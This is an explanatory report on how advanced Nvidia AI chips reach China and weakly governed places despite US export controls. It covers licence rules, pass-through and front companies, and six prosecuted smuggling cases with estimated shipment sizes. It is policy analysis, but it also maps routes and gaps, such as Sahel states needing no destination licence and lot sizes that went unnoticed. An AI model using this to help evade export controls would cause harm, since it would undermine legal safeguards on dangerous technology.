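# Grey-Market Supply of Advanced AI Chips to Restricted and Weakly Governed Destinations

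## The chips, how they are sold, and where they need a licence

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running artificial-intelligence models. The best-known ones come from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has required an export licence to send powerful AI chips to China, and it later extended the requirement to Russia, Iran and several dozen other countries. Chips still reach restricted places through shell companies, resellers and data-centre businesses that buy for unnamed customers, and some pass through countries to which the first seller could ship freely. *Diversion* means forwarding a chip, without the required licence, to a place or user other than the one the buyer declared. *Grey market* is a wider term for all trade in genuine chips outside the maker's authorised channels, some of which is legal where it happens.

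Nearly all the public evidence concerns China, and it shows more about whether chips get through than about whether a buyer ends up with a few servers or a data centre with several thousand chips. The least documented case is an operator in a weakly governed territory, where no authority reliably enforces the law, such as a collapsing state, a breakaway region or an area held by an armed group. Whether such an operator could gather thousands of up-to-date accelerators, or only small lots, depends first on what the goods physically are, who handles them on the way, and which shipments need a licence.

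### Which chips are current, and what a buyer receives

Nvidia releases its data-centre chips in named generations. Hopper dates from 2022 and includes the H100 and H200. Blackwell followed in 2024 with the B200 and B300, and Vera Rubin is the newest. As of December 2026, the current accelerators are Blackwell, Vera Rubin and their rivals from firms such as AMD. The H100 and the older A100 are still useful and still subject to export controls, but large buyers no longer order them new. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI work, doubled about every 1.4 years, while their release prices took about five years to double.

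These chips are sold in the forms below. Nvidia does not publish a price list for them, so the prices are rough figures for new goods sold through authorised channels.

| Form | Weight | Cooling | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single card (H100 or H200 in card form) | One to two kilograms | Air, from the server's own fans | $25,000 to $35,000 |
| Eight-chip server (H100, H200, B200, B300) | Roughly 130 to 150 kilograms | Usually air; some makers offer liquid | About $250,000 to $300,000 with H100s; about $500,000 with B300s |
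| 72-chip rack (Blackwell, Vera Rubin) | About 1.4 tonnes | Liquid | About $3 million to $4 million for Blackwell |

Anyone who wants Nvidia's strongest current chips has to buy them in eights or seventy-twos, because Nvidia does not sell the B200 or B300 as a card that fits an ordinary server, and its Blackwell cards are slower. The 72-chip rack works as one machine, draws more than 120 kilowatts and needs a liquid-cooling loop in the building, which rules out most improvised sites. An eight-chip server is much easier to house, though a room full of them still needs a lot of power. An H100 in such a server is rated at 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to the research group Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database. A thousand H100s therefore need about 1.4 megawatts.

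### Counting in H100s

Chip generations differ so much in speed that counting chips can mislead. Analysts therefore use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. To calculate it, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips.

The H100 performs 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the B300 about 7,000 trillion, roughly 3.5 times as many, so a lot of 1,000 B300s counts as about 3,500 H100 equivalents (H100e). The H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion, about 0.15 times as many as the H100, so 1,000 H20s count as only about 150 H100e.

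Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy, since real performance can differ from the specification sheet. The H200 has much more memory than the H100 and does better on many jobs, yet it counts as exactly one H100e. The unit is good for comparing lots to within a factor of two or so, but it doesn't show how many boxes a lot contains, which would matter to both smugglers and inspectors.

### From Nvidia to the user

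Nvidia designs its chips and hires other companies, mostly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. It sells the chips, typically mounted on boards, to server makers such as Supermicro and Dell, which add ordinary processors, storage, networking and power supplies. The server maker sells the finished machine directly to a large customer, such as a cloud company, or to a distributor, a wholesaler that supplies smaller firms. A reseller buys from the distributor and sells to the end user, or to a company that claims to be the end user. Sales often skip a step or add one.

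Each company in this chain knows its direct customer but may know little about the final user. Nvidia knows which company it sold to and, for large projects, generally knows whose data centre the chips are for, but it may know much less about servers that a distributor sells from stock. The server maker knows who placed the order, where the crates went and which end user the customer declared. A distributor knows its reseller, and the reseller deals with the buyer in person but has only the buyer's word for what happens to the machines next. Once the machines are running, the owner can rent their computing power over the internet to customers whose names appear only in the owner's records.

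Two kinds of company exploit these gaps. A pass-through company orders chips as if for its own use and then passes them on, so every earlier seller has paperwork naming a plausible user. A front data centre is a cloud or data-centre business that, investigators allege, buys chips in its own name for undisclosed users or for resale.

According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the US Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records of "direct or indirect sales" to the company. By June 2025 Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The request suggests that Nvidia holds, or can rebuild, some record of its partners' sales, but nobody outside Nvidia and the investigation can tell how complete that record is.

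Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, citing CNBC, reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's partners must now join its tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, and deliver 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients to keep their official status. Bills before Congress, including the Chip Security Act, would legally require some form of chip tracking.

### The licence rules up to January 2026

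The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls. Under the foreign direct product rule, an advanced chip made abroad with American technology stays under US law even inside a foreign-made server. An Asian company can therefore need a BIS licence to sell another Asian company a server assembled in Taiwan.

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* explains the measure as processing speed multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, leaving out any speed-up a chip gains by skipping zeros. For the H100 that is 1,980 trillion operations times 8 bits, or 15,840 TPP. (The article itself gives 7,912, because it halves a speed that already leaves the speed-up out. Anyone who starts from that number will end up with twice too many H100s in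 the sums below.)

On 7 October 2022, BIS began requiring licences to send advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. The first thresholds depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with one another. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated nearly as fast as the restricted chips they were based on but had slower links between chips. By late 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20*, Chinese developers were training models on the H800 without significant trouble.

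BIS closed that gap with a second set of rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which it released on 17 October 2023 and which took effect a month later. Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023) explains that the new rules dropped link speed as a test and judged chips by total processing performance (TPP) and TPP relative to chip area. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. Nvidia cut down the H20 to fit the rules, giving it a TPP of 2,368 (296 trillion operations per second times 8 bits).

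For destinations other than China, the 2023 rules are the more important change. They extended the licence requirement to 46 countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). Twenty-two were in Country Group D:5, BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The other 24 were in Groups D:1 and D:4, where BIS has concerns about national security and missile technology and feared that chips would be diverted elsewhere. The rules also required a licence for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever it took delivery. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur therefore already needed a licence when most other buyers in Malaysia did not.

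In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. It divided countries into three tiers, with different terms for each (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). The rule never came into use. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

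The retreat left some companies unsure whether the 2023 ownership test still applied. BIS did not settle the question until 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance confirming that the test had applied continuously since November 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises the guidance.

Meanwhile, the Trump administration had opened a lawful route to China for one class of chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, officials decide case by case on exports to China and Macau of chips below 21,000 TPP and a set memory speed. Previously, they presumed that such exports should be refused. The Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X qualify, but the B300, at about 56,000 TPP, is far above the limit.

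The licence conditions are strict. An exporter may send China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba, Macau or Venezuela. The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States, so a dealer re-exporting an H200 to China or Macau from a third country still faces a presumption of denial. The same presumption applies to anyone shipping to the remaining D:5 countries.

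Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the loosening shrinks the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The smaller figure is roughly the performance ratio of a B300 to an H200. An H200 still needs a licence, so "uncontrolled" is too strong, but the estimate gives a fair idea of what a Chinese buyer now gains from the grey market, which is current chips without the licence conditions.

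### The rule of 19 November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect when it was published three days later. An interim final rule is binding while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and replaces it with narrower controls.

The most important change for transit trade is that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to move them within those countries. None of the five belongs to Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, so before the change a seller could ship a thousand B300s to an independent Malaysian company without a licence, as long as the seller did not know of a prohibited user behind the order. BIS says the five countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.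 According to the National Law Review (2026), officials weigh each application on its merits and consider, among other things, how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

An exporter does not need a licence if the final recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The exporter must, however, report every month who took part in each transaction, who their parent companies are, where the goods went, who else will use them, and the product, quantity and date. A US cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need. The reports should give BIS a regular view of end users in the five countries, but only for the buyers it trusts most.

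In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from Group D:4 to the favoured Group A:5 and named specific parties there that may receive advanced chips without a licence, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Group A:5 members are normally exempt from the destination requirement, so the November rule names the UAE separately and still requires a licence unless the deal involves only pre-approved entities. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that officials will presume approval of licence applications.

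The other main control covers rented computing power. Until November a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could generally still rent one in a third country. Now an exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in a D:5 country or Macau. That limit equals about 758 H100s, at 15,840 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. The current B300 counts for about 56,000 TPP, so about 214 of them reach the limit, which is 27 eight-chip servers or three full racks.

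The threshold applies to the power that D:5 companies receive, whatever the size of the site. BIS counts together data centres that share work over a network, so splitting capacity between buildings does not avoid the threshold. An exporter must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, and if the operator will not supply them, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation tools, such as those that rank products in an online shop.

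Another passage may matter more to front data centres than the threshold does. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports BIS's statement that the older control on chips "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country had always covered more than deliveries to that entity. BIS says it also covers deals in which such a company was the real purchaser, directly or through others, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS invites companies that read the text more narrowly to report themselves. Nvidia's demand that partners give 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients keeps them just within the limit on remote use. If courts accept BIS's view, some past sales that the parties thought lawful were violations when they took place, and some of what many dealers considered grey-market trade was diversion.

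### Country Group D:5 and the weakly governed states

Country Group D:5 receives the harshest treatment. Officials presume denial for every licence application, apart from the H200-class opening for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the table of country groups, draws the D:5 list from the State Department's arms embargoes. The group has 22 members: Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma (Myanmar), the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Macau is not a member, so the chip rules always name it separately.

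BIS notes that the State Department's own list prevails where the two differ, as they sometimes have. A 2024 copy of the State Department list, in Caltech's *DDTC Country Policies and Embargoes*, also includes Cambodia, Cyprus, Ethiopia and Kyrgyzstan. Washington lifted the embargo on Cambodia in late 2025. An exporter would have to check the State Department's current list to see whether Ethiopia is still on it.

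An arms embargo reflects a judgement about a government or a war, and is only loosely related to how weak the government is. The table below sorts some places where the state does not control all of its territory. The choice of places is a matter of judgement, but their licence position follows from the rules.

| Position in the BIS groups | Examples | Licence for advanced accelerators |
|---|---|---|
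| In D:5 | Afghanistan, Burma, Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Lebanon, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria | Required; officials presume denial |
| In D:1 or D:4 but outside D:5 | Yemen; Georgia, with breakaway Abkhazia; Moldova, with breakaway Transnistria | Required; officials presume approval |
| In none of the three | Burkina Faso, Chad, Mali, Niger, parts of Mozambique and Nigeria | Not required on the ground of destination |

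Most of the classic collapsed states are in D:5. Yemen is the exception. The Houthi movement holds the capital and most of the populous north-west, but the country falls under the same chip rules as Vietnam and Kazakhstan. The presumption of approval there would not help the Houthis themselves, because the United States designates them as terrorists and Treasury sanctions apply regardless of country group. Breakaway regions mostly have no separate entry in the table, so Somaliland, which has governed itself since 1991, falls under the strict terms for Somalia, and Transnistria falls under the milder terms for Moldova.

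The Sahel states in the bottom row have lost large rural areas to armed groups, but the destination rules treat them like Kenya or Uruguay. BIS built these lists around China, arms embargoes and missile programmes, and has had little reason to consider who might run a data centre in northern Mali. A buyer with a D:5 parent still needs a licence there, the 12-million-TPP limit applies everywhere, sanctions cover designated groups, and exporters may not ship to a user they know is prohibited. But these controls all depend on the seller finding out who the buyer is, whereas a shipment to Somalia needs a licence regardless of the buyer.

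## Criminal cases in the United States

Between August 2025 and October 2026, the US Justice Department announced six cases against people it accuses of sending Nvidia chips to China without a licence, or of trying to. In each case, the defendants allegedly hid the buyer or the destination. The court papers give dates, values and sometimes exact numbers of machines, so they are the best public evidence on lot sizes.

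Much of that evidence still consists of unproven allegations. A federal prosecution usually opens with a criminal complaint, which rests on an investigator's sworn statement, or with an indictment, which a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecution's side. At least two men and one company have pleaded guilty in the six cases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, a review of five prosecutions published on 1 December 2026, also mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but does not link them to particular defendants. Some cases may therefore have moved past the stages given below.

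### Hundreds of chips: Janford Realtor and ALX Solutions

Janford Realtor, of Tampa, Florida, was nominally a property company, but the authorities say it never took part in a property deal. Fortune (2025) reports that the indictment describes four shipments. Two of them allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one with ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines containing H100s and the other with 50 H200s.

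The indictment as reported does not give the number of H100s in each server. This section assumes eight, the usual number for servers of this class, in all its conversions from servers to chips. On that basis, the group shipped 400 A100s and lost about 130 H100s. An A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a third of the H100's rate, so the 400 A100s come to about 126 H100e, roughly as much computing power as the group lost.

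Prosecutors charged four people living in the United States: Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen. Raymond allegedly supplied the chips through his electronics company in Alabama. According to the Justice Department, the group received more than $3.89 million by wire from China, and the government wants to confiscate the 50 H200s. Agents arrested the four in November 2025, according to MCAC's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), which reproduces the department's announcement. The announcement mentions transshipment, false paperwork and fake contracts but does not explain what first drew attention to Janford.

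In the case against ALX Solutions, a California company, the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* announced charges in August 2025 against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, for exporting "tens of millions of dollars' worth" of AI chips to China. giga.law's *Chinese Nationals in California Charged with Illegally Shipping AI Chips* gives the alleged period as October 2022, the month the controls began, to July 2025, and names the H100 among the goods. Investigators searched the company's office and seized both defendants' phones, which the Justice Department says held messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia.

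"Tens of millions" of dollars could mean $20 million or $90 million. At $25,000 to $35,000 a chip, that would buy about 600 to 3,600 H100s, or fewer if much of the money went to other products, which the complaint also covers. Over nearly three years, that is at most about 100 chips a month.

### Thousands, a few hundred at a time: Hao Global and Earthmade

The Hao Global case provides firmer evidence because the company, based near Houston, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or attempted to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They allegedly falsified the shipping papers to disguise the goods and the recipients, and more than $50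 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

At $25,000 to $35,000 a chip, $160 million is 4,600 to 6,400 chips over eight months. The total includes both completed and attempted exports, so it is unclear how many chips arrived. The Justice Department's Houston office announced the seizure of more than $50 million "in advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia makes), but the department's national release describes the seizures as Nvidia technology and cash. If nearly all of it was chips, the government stopped up to 2,000 of them. The seizures were also from the whole investigation, called Operation Gatekeeper, not only from Hsu's case.

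Operation Gatekeeper also led to charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Prosecutors allege that they worked, independently of Hsu, with a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. Buyers acting for others allegedly obtained the chips by claiming that the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence, and the goods then passed through several American warehouses described as generic computer parts. The department does not give a quantity for these shipments. After federal agents detained some of the goods, Yuan allegedly discussed a cover story for getting them released.

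Most of the sources describe China as the destination, but the Houston release says Hsu's chips went to China, Hong Kong "and other destinations in violation of U.S. export laws". It does not name the others. This is the only hint in the six cases of a restricted destination outside China.

When the department announced the case, Hsu was on bond and the court had set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. He faced up to ten years in prison. Gong and Yuan were in custody awaiting trial.

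The case against Greg Lui is larger and newer. Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a small reseller in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him two days later. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes an alleged scheme to send servers to China through third countries under false paperwork. Lui and unnamed partners allegedly bought the servers in 2023 and 2024, told the American manufacturers that the users were in permitted places such as Malaysia and Singapore, shipped the machines there and then sent them on. At the time, exporters did not need a licence to ship such goods to either country.

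The indictment documents nearly every stage of one order. STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026) recounts that in January 2024 Lui emailed a partner that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted 70 servers. Later that month he ordered 27 from an American manufacturer for about $7.614 million, which were shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. In March a partner allegedly admitted in an email to a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to a buyer in China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) identifies the chips in this order as H100s and reports that the indictment also covers A100s.

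The price of $282,000 a server supports the assumption of eight chips in each. It is within the range for a new eight-chip H100 machine and far too high for one with two or four chips. The order was therefore probably for 216 H100s, at about $35,000 per chip including the rest of the server. If the whole $300 million was spent on similar machines, Earthmade handled about 1,060 servers, or 8,500 chips. The total would be higher if many of the chips were A100s, and lower if the $300 million included a dealer's mark-up.

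Earthmade's bank records show that it received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, enough to buy roughly 500 H100s a month at the price of the 27-server order. Hsu's total, including failed attempts, comes to about 600 to 800 chips a month. The two traders used different routes, and Hsu's figure includes chips that were never exported, so the similarity may be chance. Still, the figures give a rough idea of how many chips a month a small American dealer with eager customers abroad could move before anyone stopped him.

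Lui pleaded not guilty to all three charges on 5 October 2026, and a judge granted bail of about $1.5 million, secured by his three properties. *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國 華男不認罪 家屬痛哭*, in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal, reports that Lui's lawyer, arguing that he would not flee, said Lui had known since 2025 that investigators were looking into a partner of his in New York, whose own case involved $2.5 billion. The Supermicro indictment gives the same figure. The lawyer's remark is weak evidence that the two cases are connected, but if they share people, they may also share some servers, and adding their totals could count those servers twice.

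### An order for 750 servers that failed

The largest single order with a known number of machines led to no chip deliveries. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, of Atlanta, ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company for about $170 million, in the name of a company in Thailand. 600 of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, English, Matthew Kelly of New York state and Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong had been planning since May 2023 to send such machines to China through Thailand. English signed a certificate saying that the servers were not going to China.

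In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order. By then the seller had begun a compliance review, and its staff noticed that Zheng's company was based in China. The chipmaker did its own check in early February and could not confirm that there was a genuine user in Thailand. The sale fell through. In April English tried again, ordering 500 servers for a different Thai company, all containing a controlled chip, and that order failed too.

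The three men sought 4,800 controlled chips in one order and 4,000 in the next, counting eight chips per server. The department does not name the chip, but the price of the first order fits 600 eight-chip H100 servers at about $250,000 each, plus 150 cheaper ones. The records do not show whether the seller returned the $20 million or whether the men later bought elsewhere.

Prosecutors filed complaints on 20 March 2026. Agents arrested Zheng two days later, and Kelly and English surrendered on 25 March. Much of the published evidence consists of the men's text messages, including one in which Zheng assures Kelly that nobody can use their conversation against them. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* calls the charges indictments, but the department's announcement describes only complaints. CRN also quotes Nvidia as saying the case proves its checks work, since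 the men got no chips from the company.

That is a fair reading of this case, but it has little bearing on the others, in which Nvidia's chips did reach people who allegedly had no right to them. In the Earthmade case, the buyer allegedly signed the same kind of assurance and the servers left Los Angeles anyway.

### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Supermicro (formally Super Micro Computer), a server maker in San Jose, California. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker, described in the indictment as a "fixer". The indictment does not name Supermicro, but AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial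 intelligence* (2026) reports that the company identified itself and its connection with the men in a statement that evening.

The alleged scheme relied on a pass-through company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed Company-1's executives to order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1, and a logistics company then repacked them for China. The men allegedly used encrypted messages to agree how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China each batch should go.

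Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that these purchases made up 5% of Supermicro's revenue in that period. The servers contained H100, H200 and, later, B200 chips. According to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*, the indictment alleges that Liaw pressed Company-1 to place larger orders, including for B200 servers.

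Prosecutors allege that Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. The smaller figure is a minimum because it covers only about three weeks and only servers assembled in the United States. Prosecutors have not published a total for everything that reached China. Press accounts often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled goods, as in the headline of Scannell (2026), *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*.

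Converting these sums into chips takes some guesswork, because prosecutors give no breakdown by model. At the $282,000 that Earthmade paid for an H100 server, $510 million buys about 1,800 servers, or 14,500 chips. At $500,000, which is about the current price of a B300 server and a high price for a B200 server, it buys 1,020 servers, or 8,200 chips. The range is narrower in computing power, because the more expensive servers hold faster chips. A B200 counts for about 2.3 H100e, so the money would have bought somewhere between 14,500 and 19,000 H100e. At the same prices, the full $2.5 billion would buy 40,000 to 71,000 chips.

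Official statements disagree about the number of machines. The head of the FBI's New York office spoke of "hundreds of servers" going to Chinese customers, which would imply an average price above $510,000 even if only the three weeks are counted. EconoTimes reports that Supermicro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at Company-1 in August 2025, and prosecutors allege that these were dummies standing in for machines already in China. At eight chips each, 2,107 real servers would have held about 16,900 chips. The FBI's phrase may be imprecise. The two larger estimates agree fairly well, though some of the same machines probably appear in both.

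Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, cites a court filing of 9 October 2026 for the plea. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November. Under the agreement, Sun must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it. He is in home detention in New York until his sentencing on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that he still denied the charges after Sun's plea. Liaw's next court date is 3 May 2027. Chang is in Taiwan, and US authorities treat him as a fugitive.

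Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Supermicro put Liaw and Chang on leave after the arrests and ended its relationship with Sun. The company says their alleged conduct broke its rules and that it is cooperating with the investigation.

### The lots side by side

The chip numbers below are estimates wherever the court papers give only servers or dollars. The estimates assume eight chips per server and the prices used above. For Supermicro, "sought" means what the pass-through company bought.

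| Case, alleged route and period | Chips named | Sought | Allegedly shipped | Stopped | Latest documented stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor: transshipment; completed shipments October 2024 to January 2025 | A100, H100, H200 | About 530 | 400 | About 130 | Four people indicted, November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions: Malaysia; October 2022 to July 2025 | H100 | Not stated | About 600 to 3,600 (tens of millions of dollars) | Not stated | Two people charged by complaint, August 2025 |
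| Hao Global: from the US under false papers; October 2024 to May 2025 | H100, H200 | About 4,600 to 6,400 (at least $160 million) | Not separated from attempts | Up to about 2,000 in the whole operation | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, October 2025; Gong and Yuan charged |
| Earthmade: Malaysia and Singapore; 2023 to 2024 | A100, H100 | About 8,500 (over $300 million) | About 8,500, with one order of 216 documented | Not stated | Lui pleaded not guilty, October 2026 |
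| Zheng, Kelly and English: Thailand; May 2023 to April 2024 | Not named | About 8,800 in two orders | None | About 8,800 | Three people charged by complaint, March 2026 |
| Supermicro: Taiwan and Southeast Asia; 2024 to 2025 | H100, H200, B200 | About 40,000 to 71,000 ($2.5 billion) | At least 8,200 to 14,500 in about three weeks ($510 million) | Not stated | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |

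Individual shipments are small wherever the documents give a count. Janford's two completed shipments averaged 200 A100s, the two that agents stopped held about 80 and 50 newer chips, and Earthmade's documented order was for 216 H100s. Lots in the small traders' cases therefore range from about 50 to a little over 200 chips, or about six to 27 eight-chip servers. Twenty-seven of these servers weigh about four tonnes, an ordinary load for air freight.

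Schemes involve many more chips than single shipments because traders ship repeatedly. Janford's total was in the hundreds, Hao Global's was in the thousands even after subtracting the seized chips, and Earthmade's was probably about 8,500. A typical scheme among the small traders therefore involves somewhere in the low thousands of chips, but this estimate is very uncertain because there are few cases and the size of one is known only as "tens of millions" of dollars. The Supermicro figures are much larger.

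The failed Thai orders were about twenty times as large as any single lot shown to have passed through a small trader. Their size may have contributed to the failure, since a $170 million purchase in the name of an unfamiliar company invites a closer look, but the buyer's visible connection with China also raised the seller's doubts. One failed buyer isn't enough to separate the two effects. Large sales do sometimes go through, as when Supermicro shipped far more than 750 servers to a company that was allegedly fronting for Chinese customers.

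### What the alleged insiders changed

The Supermicro case is the only one of the six in which prosecutors accuse people inside a server maker. It differs from the others most obviously in speed. Hsu's scheme came to about $20 million a month, and Earthmade took in about $18 million. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth of Supermicro servers went to China in three weeks, which would be more than thirty times either rate.

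The cases also differ in chip generation. The traders dealt in A100s, H100s and H200s, while Company-1 also ordered B200s, which Nvidia still counted among its newest products in spring 2025. Timing explains some of the difference. Earthmade's alleged scheme ended in 2024, when few B200s were on the market, and Janford's last completed shipment was in January 2025. But Hao Global was still active in May 2025, and the court papers mention nothing newer than the H200. Newer chips were scarce, and makers decided which customers got them, so a senior sales executive who vouched for a customer probably made more difference for these chips than in the market for older machines.

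According to the indictment, the insiders told Company-1 what to order and helped it prepare documents presenting it as the real user, so that Supermicro would approve the allocations internally. They allegedly could not stop the compliance checks, and the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy machines to show Supermicro's compliance staff. Liaw and Chang worked in sales and management, and their involvement evidently did not secure the compliance team's cooperation.

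CRN links the servers in the Zheng case to Supermicro as well, although the Justice Department does not name the seller. If CRN is right, Supermicro turned away a $170 million order from outsiders in early 2024 and then sold $2.5 billion of servers, much of it in the following year, to a customer that its co-founder was promoting. This would be the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison, and it would support the view that insiders explain the different outcomes. However, by 2025 Company-1 was also an established customer with warehouses, a payment history and substantial funding, none of which the Thai companies had.

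Money may explain the scale of these schemes as much as access does. Someone had to pay for $2.5 billion of servers before or soon after delivery, and the case papers point to wealthy buyers in China. Customers also funded the smaller schemes. Hao Global received over $50 million from China, and Earthmade received its $176 million from Malaysian shipping companies. Zheng, Kelly and English had at least $20 million to put down. Earthmade's case suggests that a trader with good cash flow and no alleged insider can obtain several thousand older chips. Only the case with both insiders and billions of dollars involved tens of thousands of chips, or large numbers of the newest generation.

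### What court records leave out

Court records don't cover schemes that succeeded unnoticed, or most of those that failed. The Zheng case is public because investigators later obtained the men's messages. A seller who declines an order normally has no reason to tell anyone, so there may be hundreds of refused orders for each prosecution, or only a handful. The six cases can show that chip lots of a given size got through at least once, but not how often attempts succeed.

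US prosecutions also cover only part of the trade. Prosecutors mostly charge people they can arrest, and all the individuals accused in these cases were arrested or surrendered in the United States except Chang, who remains out of reach. A dealer in Asia who buys Asian-assembled servers and never visits the United States can still break US law, but is much less likely to appear in a US court. Taiwanese prosecutors, for instance, have brought their own case over B300 servers, and investigations of the Singapore company Megaspeed have not yet led to a public US indictment.

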